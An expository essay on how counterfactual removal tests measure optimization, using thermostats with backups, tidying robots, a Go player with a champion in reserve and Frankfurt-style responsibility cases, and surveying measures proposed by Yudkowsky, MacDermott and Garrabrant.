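# Strong Controllers Whose Removal Changes Little: Backups and Counterfactual Tests of Optimization

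## A controller whose removal changes nothing

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and runs the heating until the room reaches a set temperature. It is a textbook example of a *controller*, a part of a system that senses a quantity and acts to bring it to a target. The *target* may be a single value (20 degrees) or a set of acceptable outcomes (anything from 19 to 21). Bodies have controllers for blood sugar and salt, and cars, ovens and power stations have controllers too. Pushing outcomes towards a target is the simplest case of what some researchers call *optimization*, a term they also apply to what chess players and natural selection do.

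The obvious way to find out how much a controller does is to remove it and see what changes. This works for a lone thermostat in winter, because the room gets cold without it. But when a controller has a backup, removing it can change little or nothing, even if it was doing a lot, because the backup takes over.

### Two thermostats in one room

Suppose a room starts 10 degrees below its set point and is so well insulated that it neither gains nor loses heat by itself. A thermostat removes 1% of the remaining gap at each time step, so the gap is 9.9 degrees after one step, 9.801 after two, and $10 \times 0.99^n$ after $n$ steps. After 1,000 steps the gap is about 0.0004 degrees, whereas without the thermostat it would still be 10.

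Now install a second thermostat with the same set point, which also removes 1% of whatever gap it finds at each step. The two together multiply the gap by $0.99 \times 0.99$ per step, so after 1,000 steps it is $10 \times 0.99^{2000}$, or about 0.00000002 degrees. (If both act on the same reading instead of taking turns, the factor is 0.98 rather than 0.9801, and the answer rounds to the same figure.)

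Removing either thermostat raises the gap from 0.00000002 degrees to 0.0004, a change too small for a household thermometer to show. Removing both raises it to 10 degrees. Someone who ran only the two single removals and added up the results would credit the pair with less than a thousandth of a degree, although together they reduce the gap by about 10 degrees.

The second thermostat seems to do almost nothing only when the gap from the set point is measured in degrees, after the room has had time to settle. Early on, at step 69, the room with one thermostat is about 5 degrees from the set point, while the room with two is about 2.5 degrees from it. Measured as a ratio, even the final gap differs greatly, since it is more than 20,000 times larger with one thermostat than with two.

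Even those differences disappear if the second thermostat stays idle while the first one works and starts the moment the first one fails. With both in place, only the first heats, and the gap after 1,000 steps is 0.0004 degrees. Without the first, the backup runs from the start and the gap is again 0.0004 degrees. Without the backup, the first thermostat carries on as before. Each single removal therefore makes a difference of exactly zero at every step.

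| Gap after 1,000 steps, in degrees | Backup runs all the time | Backup waits for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both thermostats in place | 0.00000002 | 0.0004 |
| First thermostat removed | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Second thermostat removed | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Both removed | 10 | 10 |

(The exact zero needs an instant switchover. If the backup takes 50 steps to start, removing the first thermostat leaves a gap of about 0.0007 degrees instead of 0.0004.)

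### Active and standby backups

Engineers call both arrangements *redundancy*. Electropedia's *redundancy* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Vocabulary, defines it as "provision of more than one means for performing a function". They call a second controller an *active backup* if it works on the same target at the same time as the first, and a *standby backup* if it acts only when the first one fails. IALA's *Standby redundancy*, from a dictionary of lighthouses and other aids to navigation, describes equipment that stays inoperative until the primary means fails.

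A backup makes a system more reliable. In a worked example from Hanover College, two active components that each work with probability 0.90 give a system that works with probability 0.99, because the system fails only when both components fail (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, if the failures are independent). With the same numbers, removing one of the room's two thermostats raises the chance of a cold winter from 1% to 10%. The removal makes no difference in winters when the remaining thermostat works, which is nine winters out of ten. This calculation is simplified, since real backups can start late or fail together with the thing they back up.

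### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation knew this pattern long before it was applied to thermostats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Lewis, whose 1973 theory dominated the field for decades, started from the idea that a cause makes a difference to what would have happened without it. The simplest test based on this idea is the *but-for* test, which requires that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. It fails in two kinds of case, which match the two wirings.

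In *overdetermination*, two causes both operate and either alone would have been enough, as in the room with an active backup. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) gives the example of two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so neither throw passes the but-for test.

In *preemption*, one cause operates and thereby keeps a second, sufficient cause from operating, as in the room with a standby backup. Beckers retells a story by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock in which a trainee assassin shoots and kills a victim. A supervisor was standing by and would have fired if the trainee had lost their nerve. The victim would have died either way, so the trainee's shot fails the but-for test too, even though no one else fired.

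Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* that in both preemption and overdetermination, changing any one of the candidate causes leaves the outcome as it was. In the preemption story, hardly anyone doubts that the trainee caused the death. Likewise, the first thermostat warmed the room and the idle one did not, and the heating bill would confirm this. People are less sure about overdetermination. Beckers reports the intuitive verdict that each rock is a cause by itself, whereas Lewis thought such cases drew no clear judgement and made poor tests for a theory. The standby version is therefore the cleaner counterexample to the but-for test, because it has a definite answer that the test misses.

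Whether an active backup makes the outcome overdetermined also depends on how strict the target is. If the target is to stay within a hundredth of a degree of the set point, either thermostat alone can meet it, so the outcome is overdetermined. If the target is a ten-thousandth of a degree with the same setup, one thermostat alone fails because it leaves an error of 0.0004 degrees. Only the pair succeeds, so removing either thermostat causes failure.

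Counting every difference in outcome, however small, does not rescue the but-for test, because it admits too many causes and still misses some controllers. Under this stricter test, each thermostat may have made a difference after all, since a room 0.0004 degrees from its set point is not in exactly the same state as one 0.00000002 degrees from it. Philosophers have tried the same move on a case where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, and one can insist that the later shattering is a different event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls events under this reading *fragile*, and reports that Lewis rejected the idea as a general policy because it creates far too many causes. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, for example, the victim's dinner becomes a cause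 of the death. By the same standard, a cat asleep on the rug would be helping to control the room's temperature. The stricter test also fails for a standby backup that switches on instantly, because the temperatures with and without the first thermostat are identical.

### The removal test, the baseline and bits

The experiment on the room is a *removal test*, which compares the outcome with the controller present to the outcome with it absent. Some people have used such a test to define optimization. Daniel Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes, and argues against, definitions by which a system is optimizing for a goal if and only if the goal is achieved better than it would be if the system did not exist, or if its parts were scrambled at random. By such a definition, the first thermostat in the standby room is not optimizing for warmth, because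 the room would be just as warm without it.

Every removal test compares the actual result with a *baseline*, which is an outcome or the probabilities of outcomes. The first thermostat's baseline is a gap of 10 degrees if it is alone in the room and 0.0004 degrees if there is a backup. In both rooms the same device takes the same readings and runs the same heater, and in the standby version it also delivers the same heat at every step. All of the change in its score comes from the baseline.

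The best-known numerical measure of optimization has a baseline in it too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed it in *Optimization* (2008) and developed it a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all possible outcomes from worst to best, find the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the actual outcome, and take minus its base-2 logarithm:

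$$\text{bits of optimization} = -\log_2 P_0(\text{an outcome at least as good as the actual one})$$

Here $P_0$ stands for the baseline probabilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes. If the eight are equally likely, the probability of doing at least this well is 2/8, so the score is $-\log_2(1/4) = 2$ bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits. Each further bit halves the probability, so a score of 20 bits corresponds to a probability of about one in a million.

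For the thermostat, "better" means closer to the set point. Suppose that with no working controller a room has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending up within a hundredth of a degree. A thermostat that gets it there scores at least 10 bits. Now let the baseline be the same room without this thermostat but with a reliable backup. The chance of ending up that close is almost 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and a thermostat that only just meets that standard scores almost nothing. (Which of these baselines Yudkowsky's measure calls for is a matter of dispute, because the original posts support more than one reading.)

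### The same structure elsewhere

Nothing here is special to heating. A boiler may have two relief valves, either of which can release the pressure alone, and a nuclear reactor has several systems that can each shut it down. A person who gives away a kidney usually goes on living with the other one, which keeps the blood's salt and water in balance by itself, and biologists who delete a gene often find that the organism grows about as well as before because another gene covers the same function. Competitive markets have a looser version. If one bakery in a large town closes, its rivals sell more bread and the price hardly moves, so a removal test on any single bakery suggests that it did little to feed the town. (No baker has to be aiming at the price of bread or the total supply for this to happen, which makes a market less like a pair of thermostats than a pair of kidneys is.)

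In all of these cases, a part does its job, often very well, but the world would look much the same without it. What does a comparison with and without the controller measure, and is that optimization? *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, states that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it".

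There are four main answers. The first is to keep the removal test and define optimization as the difference a controller makes, so that a controller with a perfect backup does none. The second is to measure the whole system instead of its parts, as Alex Flint does in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defines an *optimizing system* as a complete system, here the room with both its thermostats, that tends to move from many starting states to a few target states despite disturbances. The third is to leave the controller in place and measure its response, by disturbing the temperature and checking whether the heating changes to cancel the disturbance. The fourth is to repeat the removal test with the backups disabled. This is in line with Beckers's suggestion about causes in general, in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), to ask whether the effect would depend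 on the cause if there were no backup process.

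## Optimization as the difference a controller makes

The first answer is to accept the result of the removal test, even when a thermostat that heats the whole room gets no credit because it has a perfect backup.

One advantage of defining optimization this way is that anyone can run the experiment. Matt MacDermott, who worked on measures of optimization in 2023 with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, describes it for a robot that tidies a room. The experimenter sets up a messy room and records what happens with the robot in it, then sets up the same mess and records what happens without the robot. People need to agree that a tidy room is better than an untidy one, but they don't need a theory of how the robot works.

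In a simulation, the runs with and without a controller can use the same random draws. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which software agents fight a simulated fire, and a replay leaves out one agent's contribution. When both runs used the same draws for the fire, leaving an agent out never improved the result. When the replay used fresh draws, the agent appeared to do harm in 47% of 65,536 samples, because chance differences between the runs also affected the result. The two methods agree on average, but sharing draws gives much less noisy estimates.

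The removal test is also useful to someone who owns two tidying robots and wants to sell one, because they need to know how much untidier the room will get. It doesn't matter that the robot they sell is an excellent tidier if the other one would do its work.

Finally, the test does not count what would have happened anyway as optimization. A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows why this matters, using a ranking that puts "the laws of physics continue unbroken" above a huge number of ways of breaking them. Everything achieves the top outcome, so if the score depends only on how many outcomes are worse, even a brick scores very high. The commenter concludes that any measure needs a counterfactual for comparison, such as the world with no optimizer or with something else in its place.

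### Two readings of Yudkowsky's measure

Yudkowsky's score in bits requires a baseline probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. *Measuring Optimization Power* supports two readings of where that probability comes from.

One way to measure optimization is to count outcomes in a fixed space. If a room has 2,048 possible arrangements and only one is tidy, a tidy room scores 11 bits. The other is to measure how improbable the result would be "in the absence of optimization". If an untended room ends up in a random arrangement, this also gives 11 bits, so with a single robot it may not matter which measure we use.

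With a backup robot, the two ways of scoring give very different results. The room still has 2,048 arrangements, so by counting, a tidy room still scores 11 bits, whoever tidied it. That score is a property of the room, and nothing in the calculation attributes it to anyone. If the score is instead based on how likely a tidy room would be without the first robot, a good backup cuts it to almost zero, as it did for the thermostat.

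The phrase about absence is also ambiguous. The 2008 post asks how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimization processes at all, which removes the backup along with the robot. A summary from the LessWrong wiki, included in a 2012 reposting of *Measuring Optimization Power*, instead asks how improbable it is that a process would have its goals fulfilled if "that process were not present". For two robots, the original wording gives 11 bits and the wiki's wording gives nearly zero. The difference-making view requires the wiki's version, because only that version tests the removal of a single controller.

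The post also treats the score as a measure of evidence: an outcome that would be very surprising without optimization is a strong sign that some optimization took place. This gives the near-zero score a perfectly good meaning. With a reliable backup in the house, a tidy room is almost no evidence that the first robot was ever there. (Someone who watched it pick up the socks has better evidence, of course, but that evidence comes from the robot's behaviour and not from the state of the room.)

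Yudkowsky also describes a case where this kind of baseline misleads people. Humans give little credit for solutions they find obvious, even ones a chimpanzee could never find, because a human mind reaches them without apparent effort and so they seem probable. He offers this as one reason people say machines still aren't intelligent at all. In effect, these people have included themselves in the baseline as the backup, so they measure only what the machine adds to a world that already contains a capable human. That may be very little even if the machine is capable too.

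### The tidying robot in numbers

MacDermott supposes that without the robot the room would be tidy with probability 1/2048. The robot gets it tidy, so it scores

$$-\log_2 \frac{1}{2048} = 11 \text{ bits}.$$

Now add a second robot, which would tidy the room with probability 1023/1024 if the first one were absent. The first robot's score becomes

$$-\log_2 \frac{1023}{1024} \approx 0.0014 \text{ bits}.$$

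The first robot is the same machine doing the same work, but its owner has cut its score by a factor of about 7,800 by buying another one. The second robot does no better. If the first never fails, the room is certain to be tidy without the second, which therefore scores zero. Removing both still costs 11 bits. (Sharing those 11 bits between the robots takes a different calculation.)

Even without a backup, the robot's score of 11 bits depends on someone's beliefs about what would have happened to the room without it. MacDermott accepts that the more confident one is that the room would have stayed untidy, the more of an optimizer the robot appears to be. If one is certain, the baseline probability of a tidy room is zero and the score is infinite. Some commenters found it strange that a measure of something happening in the world should depend on anyone's beliefs. One of them argued that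 finding the right default probabilities is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a measure can reflect this only if its default probabilities differ between the two places.

MacDermott's controlled experiment is a fair reply because it replaces beliefs with frequencies, but it can require many rooms. If a messy room left alone has a 1/2048 chance of becoming tidy, someone who left 2,048 of them alone would have a 37% chance of finding none tidy, and would then have no firm upper limit on the robot's score.

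### Why a perfect backup always gives zero

In 2023 MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel set out what a good measure of optimization should satisfy. Their measure takes three inputs: a default distribution $p$ (the probabilities of outcomes without the action), a distribution $p_a$ (the probabilities with it), and a utility function $u$, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. They wanted the following from it:

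- Continuity: the score varies continuously with the probabilities and utilities.
- Invariance under scaling: multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
- Invariance under translation: so does adding a constant to all of them.
- Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action that leaves the average utility where it was scores zero.
- Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility scores higher.
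- Convex-linearity: choosing between two actions at random gives the corresponding average of their scores.
- "Interesting and not weird", an informal requirement that the measure should tell people something that expected utility alone does not, and should not depend on irrelevant details.

They then proved that the six formal requirements leave few options for meeting the seventh. Any measure that meets all six is the expected utility of the action, rescaled and shifted so that the default scores zero. If a tidy room is worth 1 and an untidy one 0, the simplest such measure is the rise in the probability of a tidy room over the default. A robot that succeeds with probability 0.9999 scores about 0.9994 if the default probability is 1/2048, but only 0.0009 if a backup raises the default to 0.999.

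For backups, the requirement that matters is zero for unchanged expected utility:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u] = \mathbb{E}_{p}[u] \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{score} = 0.$$

Let $p$ be the distribution of outcomes without the robot. If the robot has a perfect backup, each outcome is as likely without it as with it, so $p$ and $p_a$ are the same distribution and the two averages are equal for any $u$. The score is therefore zero under any formula that meets the requirement, whether or not it meets the others. Giving the robot a positive score means dropping that requirement or letting $p$ stand for something other than the robot's absence.

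Without a comparison to the default, Yudkowsky's own measure can give a positive score to a controller that changes nothing. Suppose a room would be tidy half the time by default, and a robot leaves it tidy half the time. A tidy room scores 1 bit and an untidy one scores 0, so the robot averages half a bit.

A commenter on the requirements asked why optimization should follow expected utility. Someone who wants money can get a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, even though the robbery is harder. Perhaps optimization concerns how difficult an outcome is to achieve, not how desirable it is. The opposing intuition is that only useful optimization deserves credit. The same disagreement applies to a backed-up controller, which may be doing something difficult that benefits nobody.

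Scott Garrabrant, another researcher, proposed a measure that gives up convex-linearity and keeps the other five formal requirements. It asks for the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would give a result at least as good as the actual one. The measure of disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of scoring how far one probability distribution is from another. For a room that is tidy with probability $q$ by default and with probability $r$ (greater than $q$) with the robot, the score is

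$$q \log_2 \frac{q}{r} + (1-q) \log_2 \frac{1-q}{1-r}.$$

For a robot with $r = 0.9999$ and a default of 1/2048, the two terms are about −0.005 and 13.28, so the score is about 13.3 bits. With a default of 0.999, the terms are about −0.0013 and 0.0033, so the score is 0.002 bits.

The first figure exceeds 11 bits because this formula measures how much less likely the robot makes the default outcome, an untidy room. The robot cuts that probability from nearly 1 to 1 in 10,000, and $\log_2 10{,}000$ is about 13.3. If the robot never fails, then $r = 1$, the last denominator is zero and the score is infinite, even if the backup would have succeeded 99.9% of the time. If the backup never fails either, the score is zero. Garrabrant's measure therefore agrees with the removal test about perfect backups, but gives the opposite result for an infallible controller with a very good backup.

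### What takes the controller's place

"Without the controller" can mean several things, and with a backup in the room the choice can decide the result.

The well-insulated room again starts 10 degrees too cold. The first thermostat's heater can add at most 0.1 degrees per step, which is 1% of the initial gap and therefore what the thermostat calls for at the start. The backup removes 1% of the current gap and can both heat and cool. The table gives the room's average error in degrees after 1,000 steps.

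| First thermostat | No backup | Backup runs all the time |
|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 0.0004 too cold | 0.00000002 too cold |
| Absent, or present with its heater off | 10 too cold | 0.0004 too cold |
| Heater on at random, half the time | 40 too warm | 5 too warm |
| Heater stuck at 0.1 degrees per step | 90 too warm | 10 too warm |
| Heater stuck at 0.01 degrees per step (its average when alone) | 0.0004 too cold | 1 too warm |

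The backup compensates almost perfectly for an absent thermostat, but not for a heater that acts at random. That heater adds 0.05 degrees per step on average, and the backup removes that much only once the room is 5 degrees too warm. By this test the first thermostat makes a difference of 5 degrees, compared with 0.0004 when it is absent. Most people would say that the 5 degrees measure the harm done by a broken heater, not the good done by a working thermostat. A standby backup could do even worse. If it starts only when the first heater stops, it never starts, and the room ends up 40 degrees too warm.

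Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, reject random action as a baseline for a similar reason. Its effect depends on the environment. An AI agent pressing buttons at random in Minecraft would hardly change anything, so the result would be close to that of having no agent. In other environments, random actions could wreck everything.

In the last row of the table, a heater stuck at the lone thermostat's average output delivers the same total heat, so at the 1,000th step the thermostat appears to have made no difference, even with no backup. But if the room starts colder, at 12 degrees below the set point, the stuck heater leaves it about 2 degrees too cold, while the thermostat still gets it to within a thousandth of a degree. Removing the thermostat tests whether the room needs its heat, but freezing its output keeps the heat and so tests whether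 the thermostat needs to respond to the temperature.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an AI system driving a car on a highway, where taking no action probably means a crash. They also distinguish an agent that takes no action from one that was never deployed, because an inactive agent's presence can still have effects. A switched-off robot in a doorway could keep the second robot out of the room. The distinction made no difference in the wildfire test, where deleting an agent's fire-fighting, keeping its movement but not its fire-fighting, and making it stand still all gave the same immediate credit in all 256 cases.

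That agreement depended partly on keeping the other agents' actions fixed, which is convenient but gives a standby backup no chance to step in. The first thermostat in the standby room would get credit for all the heat it delivered, as if it had no backup. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) also keeps the other agents' inputs fixed, and replaces an agent's action with one drawn at random from its own past actions. This requires no extra simulation and no knowledge of the particular environment.

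The timing of the baseline also matters. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes three baselines from research on how AI systems can avoid unnecessary side effects: the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing all along, and the state that results if it does nothing from the previous step onwards. The starting state is a poor choice for judging a controller because the comparison then includes every change that happened for other reasons, such as the movement of a clock's hands, an example mentioned in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In the room with a backup, using this baseline would attribute all 10 degrees to the first thermostat even if that thermostat had been unplugged.

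A test that removes one action at a time and measures only the final result will miss nearly everything the lone thermostat does. Suppose the thermostat skips one step and then carries on. Just after the skipped step, the room is colder by 1% of the remaining gap, and over 1,000 steps these immediate differences add up to the full 10 degrees. By the end, however, one skipped step leaves the room only 0.000004 degrees colder, because the later steps act as backups and make up for it. A thousand of these final differences add up to only 0.004 degrees.

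*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a later paper by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), also uses random action as a baseline, but for the system's behaviour rather than the outcome. It scores a system by how much better one can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or right. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2, or one bit), and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19.

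A perfect backup still reduces the score to zero, because the mouse's choice then makes no difference to whether it gets the cheese. But suppose someone brings cheese to 1,023 out of every 1,024 mice that go the wrong way. Going the right way is still slightly better, and MacDermott and colleagues designed the measure to ignore the scale of utilities, so a mouse that always goes the right way gets the full 0.69. In a removal test, the same backup would lower the score almost to zero.

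Alex Altair, who has also worked on measuring optimization, proposed a baseline that needs no substitute for the controller. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) calls the result "counterfactual optimization". Take many starting conditions of the system, find how many bits each one gains on average over a period, and compare the actual gain with that average:

$$\text{counterfactual optimization} = \text{actual gain} - \text{average gain over the starting conditions}.$$

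This allows for systems that tend to improve by default, but the score depends on which starting conditions go into the average. Suppose a room gains 11 bits if it has a working thermostat and none otherwise. If its only thermostat works in half of the starting conditions, the average gain is 5.5 bits, so a room where it works scores 11 − 5.5 = 5.5 bits. Adding a second thermostat that independently works half the time raises the average to 8.25 bits, because three-quarters of the starting conditions now gain 11 bits. A room where both work then scores only 2.75 bits. If the average covers only rooms with working thermostats, even a thermostat with no backup scores zero, because every room in the average gains 11 bits.

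### Forgetting the agent, and perhaps its backups

Abram Demski, who writes on the theory of agents, pointed out a difficulty that arises before one chooses a substitute. He used Yudkowsky's example of a friend who drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict that they will reach the airport. One might score the friend's driving by imagining random turns at every junction and asking how often they would lead to the airport in good time.

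Demski objects that the visitor doesn't expect this to happen. The turns may look random to the visitor, who still expects nearly every route to end at the airport because the friend is driving there. To get the baseline, the visitor must forget that the friend is steering towards anything while still remembering the streets and the traffic. People can often do this by intuition, but a general procedure would have to identify the agent before it could forget it, which requires some way of detecting agents. Demski therefore regards the measure as a check on agents that someone has already found, not as a way of finding them.

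Backups make it harder to decide where to draw the boundary around the controller. Suppose a separate computer directs both tidying robots. The removal test gives 0.0014 bits if we draw the boundary around the first robot and 11 bits if we draw it around the computer. Neither choice is a mistake, and the test can't determine which to use, because we have to draw the boundary before running it.

Altair's *Draft* suggests finding the boundary by experiment. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, one could change some cells, run the grid again and see whether the optimization survives. If it doesn't, the optimizer is in those cells. This is a removal test, so it fails when there is a backup. If one disables either robot alone, the room still gets tidy, which suggests that the optimizer is in neither. Altair accepts that some optimizers have no single location,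 and gives the example of life on Earth, which would grow back over any square mile cleared of it. The method can also identify the wrong place. Changing some blank cells might create a pattern that moves across the grid and destroys the optimizer, even though those cells were never part of it.

Yudkowsky's original wording specifies a baseline with no optimization processes around, which implies that we should forget the backups as well as the agent. Doing so restores the 11 bits. But it is hard to know where to stop, since the owner or a flatmate might have tidied the room if both robots had failed.

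Marklund and colleagues designed an example to define catastrophes caused by AI, but it also shows why this matters. A point moves around a 48-by-48 grid, and people want it near one particular square. Past human activity has brought it fairly close, and without an AI agent, human activity moves it a step closer 80% of the time. The expected value of this course of events is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from what people do next. A course of events unrelated to what people want has an expected value of 0.

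Suppose an AI agent took over and steered exactly as well as the people would have. The agent adds nothing compared with letting the people steer. It appears to add 7.8 compared with a world in which nobody had steered, but more than half of that comes from a starting position it had no part in. Ignoring all the other optimizers therefore gives the agent credit for what would have happened anyway, which is the error the removal test was meant to correct.

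A defender of the difference-making view therefore does better to leave the backups in the baseline and accept a score of zero. That is the right score for someone deciding whether to sell a robot, but it describes the robot and its surroundings together.

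## Counterexamples to the removal test, and the replies

The removal test has counterexamples when it is treated as a definition, though it may suit someone selling a robot. Daniel Filan criticizes definitions under which a system optimizes for a goal if and only if the goal is achieved better than it would be with the system missing or scrambled. He gives examples of things that pass this test but aren't optimizers, and of optimizers that fail it.

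### Passing the test without optimizing

One counterexample, which Filan got from Abram Demski, is a cap screwed onto a bottle of water. The cap keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill. If an open bottle had a 1 in 1,024 chance of keeping its water for a year, a cap that kept it in would score 10 bits, as many as a thermostat that beat the same odds. But the cap is just a rigid object that somebody made to keep water in bottles, and it doesn't sense or adjust anything.

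Filan did not find the bottle cap example very compelling, because Yudkowsky's definition excludes things that are easier to describe as plain objects than as optimizers, and a bottle cap is easier to describe that way.

That reply doesn't work for Filan's liver, which is too complicated to describe as a lump of a certain shape. Without a liver, Filan would die and stop earning, so the liver raises Filan's bank balance. Given how the rest of the body works, it is even hard to think of anything a liver could do to raise the balance much further. Yet the liver breaks down toxins, builds proteins and makes chemicals for digestion, so it seems wrong to call it an optimizer of money.

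A liver may well be optimizing for something, so the mistake here is about the goal. Its removal would also lower its owner's chess rating and the number of postcards they send each year, and by the definition it optimizes for all of these. (Flint, who defines optimization for whole systems, has his own answer to the liver case.)

One reader suggested a weaker conclusion, that anything that passes the test for a goal is at least the product of an optimizer with that goal. This works for the cap, since its designer wanted the water to stay in. Filan replied that the weaker conclusion would also imply that the earth's crust is the product of something that optimizes for the number of Holiday Inns.

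Adding a condition to the definition, such as that an optimizer must sense what it affects, would rule out the cap. But extra conditions can only exclude things, so they don't help when a real optimizer fails the removal test.

### A Go player with a champion in reserve

Filan's later note, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, describes such an optimizer. Filan is playing Go, imagining what would follow from various moves and choosing those that make a win more likely. The Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind Filan, who doesn't know it. If Filan dies, vanishes or starts to play really badly, Shin will take over and do an even better job of winning.

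Suppose a player beats a certain opponent 60% of the time, and the player's side forfeits if nobody is there to move. The table shows how the player's score on the removal test depends on who, if anyone, would take over.

| In reserve | Chance of winning without the player | Difference the player makes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | +0.60 |
| A weaker player | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| An equally good player | 0.60 | 0 |
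| Shin Jinseo | 0.99 | −0.39 |

The player thinks the same thoughts and makes the same moves in every row, but the definition counts them as optimizing for winning in the first two rows and not in the third. In the last row, the side loses 40% of the time with the player and 1% of the time without, so the player counts as optimizing for *losing*. The player fails the test for the goal they have and passes it for the opposite goal, so Filan's example is a counterexample to both halves of the definition.

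A defender of the difference-making view who accepts a score of zero for a perfectly backed-up robot also has to accept a negative score for this player. A team manager would be right to act on that score, since the team would do better without the player, but it is a strange description of someone who searches for winning moves and usually finds them.

The example also applies to the clause about scrambling. Shin watches the moves and takes over if they are bad, so he covers for a scrambled player as well as a missing one. The standby thermostat, by contrast, never starts if the first heater runs at random.

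### Frankfurt's idle intervener

The structure comes from a debate about moral responsibility. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969) set out to refute the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Almost nobody questioned this principle at the time. He begins with a man called Jones who decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that.

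If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he is not responsible for the act. If he is so stubborn that no threat could move him, he is responsible, but the threat never took away his alternatives. Frankfurt is interested in a Jones who would have given in to the threat but acts only on his earlier decision. This Jones seems fully responsible, even though the threat would have led him to do the same thing anyway.

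A critic can object that this Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty. So Frankfurt introduces Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. He might be able to predict the choice because Jones's face always twitches before one choice and never before the other. If Jones were about to choose something else, Black would force the choice he wants by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain. Jones chooses what Black wants, so Black does nothing. According to Frankfurt, Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. In a footnote, Frankfurt adds that a machine or natural forces could play Black's part, so the argument doesn't depend on a second person's intentions.

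*Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* lays the argument out in steps, and they carry over to Go:

1. With nobody behind them, the player is optimizing for a win.
2. The only thing Shin's arrival adds is a bystander who does nothing, and an idle bystander cannot change whether the player is optimizing.
3. So the player is still optimizing for a win with Shin in the room.

The dispute is about the second step. Anyone who defines optimization as the difference a controller makes has to reject that step, because under this definition an idle backup can completely change how much the controller counts as optimizing.

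Frankfurt's defence of the step resembles a removal test. He argues that if we took away whatever closed off Jones's alternatives, Jones would still have done the same thing for the same reasons. Jones still acts if we remove Black, but he also still acts if we remove his own decision, because Black then makes him. A test based only on whether the act occurs gives the same result for both removals.

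Removing Black leaves the whole course of events the same, but removing Jones's own decision changes how and why the act occurs. The two thermostats in the standby room differ in the same way. Removing the idle one does not affect the heating, while removing the working one leaves the temperature unchanged but makes another heater supply the heat. So Frankfurt's argument allows comparisons with and without a part, provided that they compare how the result came about as well as the result.

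Filan's version is less vulnerable than Frankfurt's original to one well-known objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) presents this objection as a dilemma about the sign that Black watches for. If the sign determines what Jones will choose, people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If it doesn't, he could still have chosen otherwise. The dilemma has little force against a case about optimization, since few people think a thermostat or a Go program stops optimizing because its behaviour is determined.

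Alvarez argues in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’* that no mechanism could make a person perform an action they cannot avoid, because it would not be their action. Shin doesn't need to make anybody act, because he plays the moves himself.

### Guiding an outcome without being able to change it

The philosopher John Martin Fischer used these cases to distinguish two kinds of control. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an agent has *regulative control* if alternatives are open to them, while *guidance control* doesn't require alternatives.

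Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. Sally steers to the right, and the instructor is happy to let her. If she had shown any sign of going another way, the instructor would have steered the car to the right. Sally can't change where the car goes, so she lacks regulative control over its direction, but she is the one guiding it.

Fischer and Ravizza test for guidance control by asking whether the mechanism that actually produces the action responds to reasons. Jones's deliberation passes if it would have led him to choose differently given strong enough reasons to do so. The test leaves out the intervener and doesn't require that Jones could have brought about such a situation himself. Fischer (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, calls this an "actual-sequence" model of responsibility.

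The name could mislead, because the model still relies on a comparison with things that didn't happen. It compares how the same mechanism responds to different inputs, whereas the removal test compares having the mechanism with not having it. By this standard, the first thermostat in the standby room guides the temperature, since it heats because the room is cold and would have stopped if the room had been warm, but it lacks regulative control over whether the room ends up warm.

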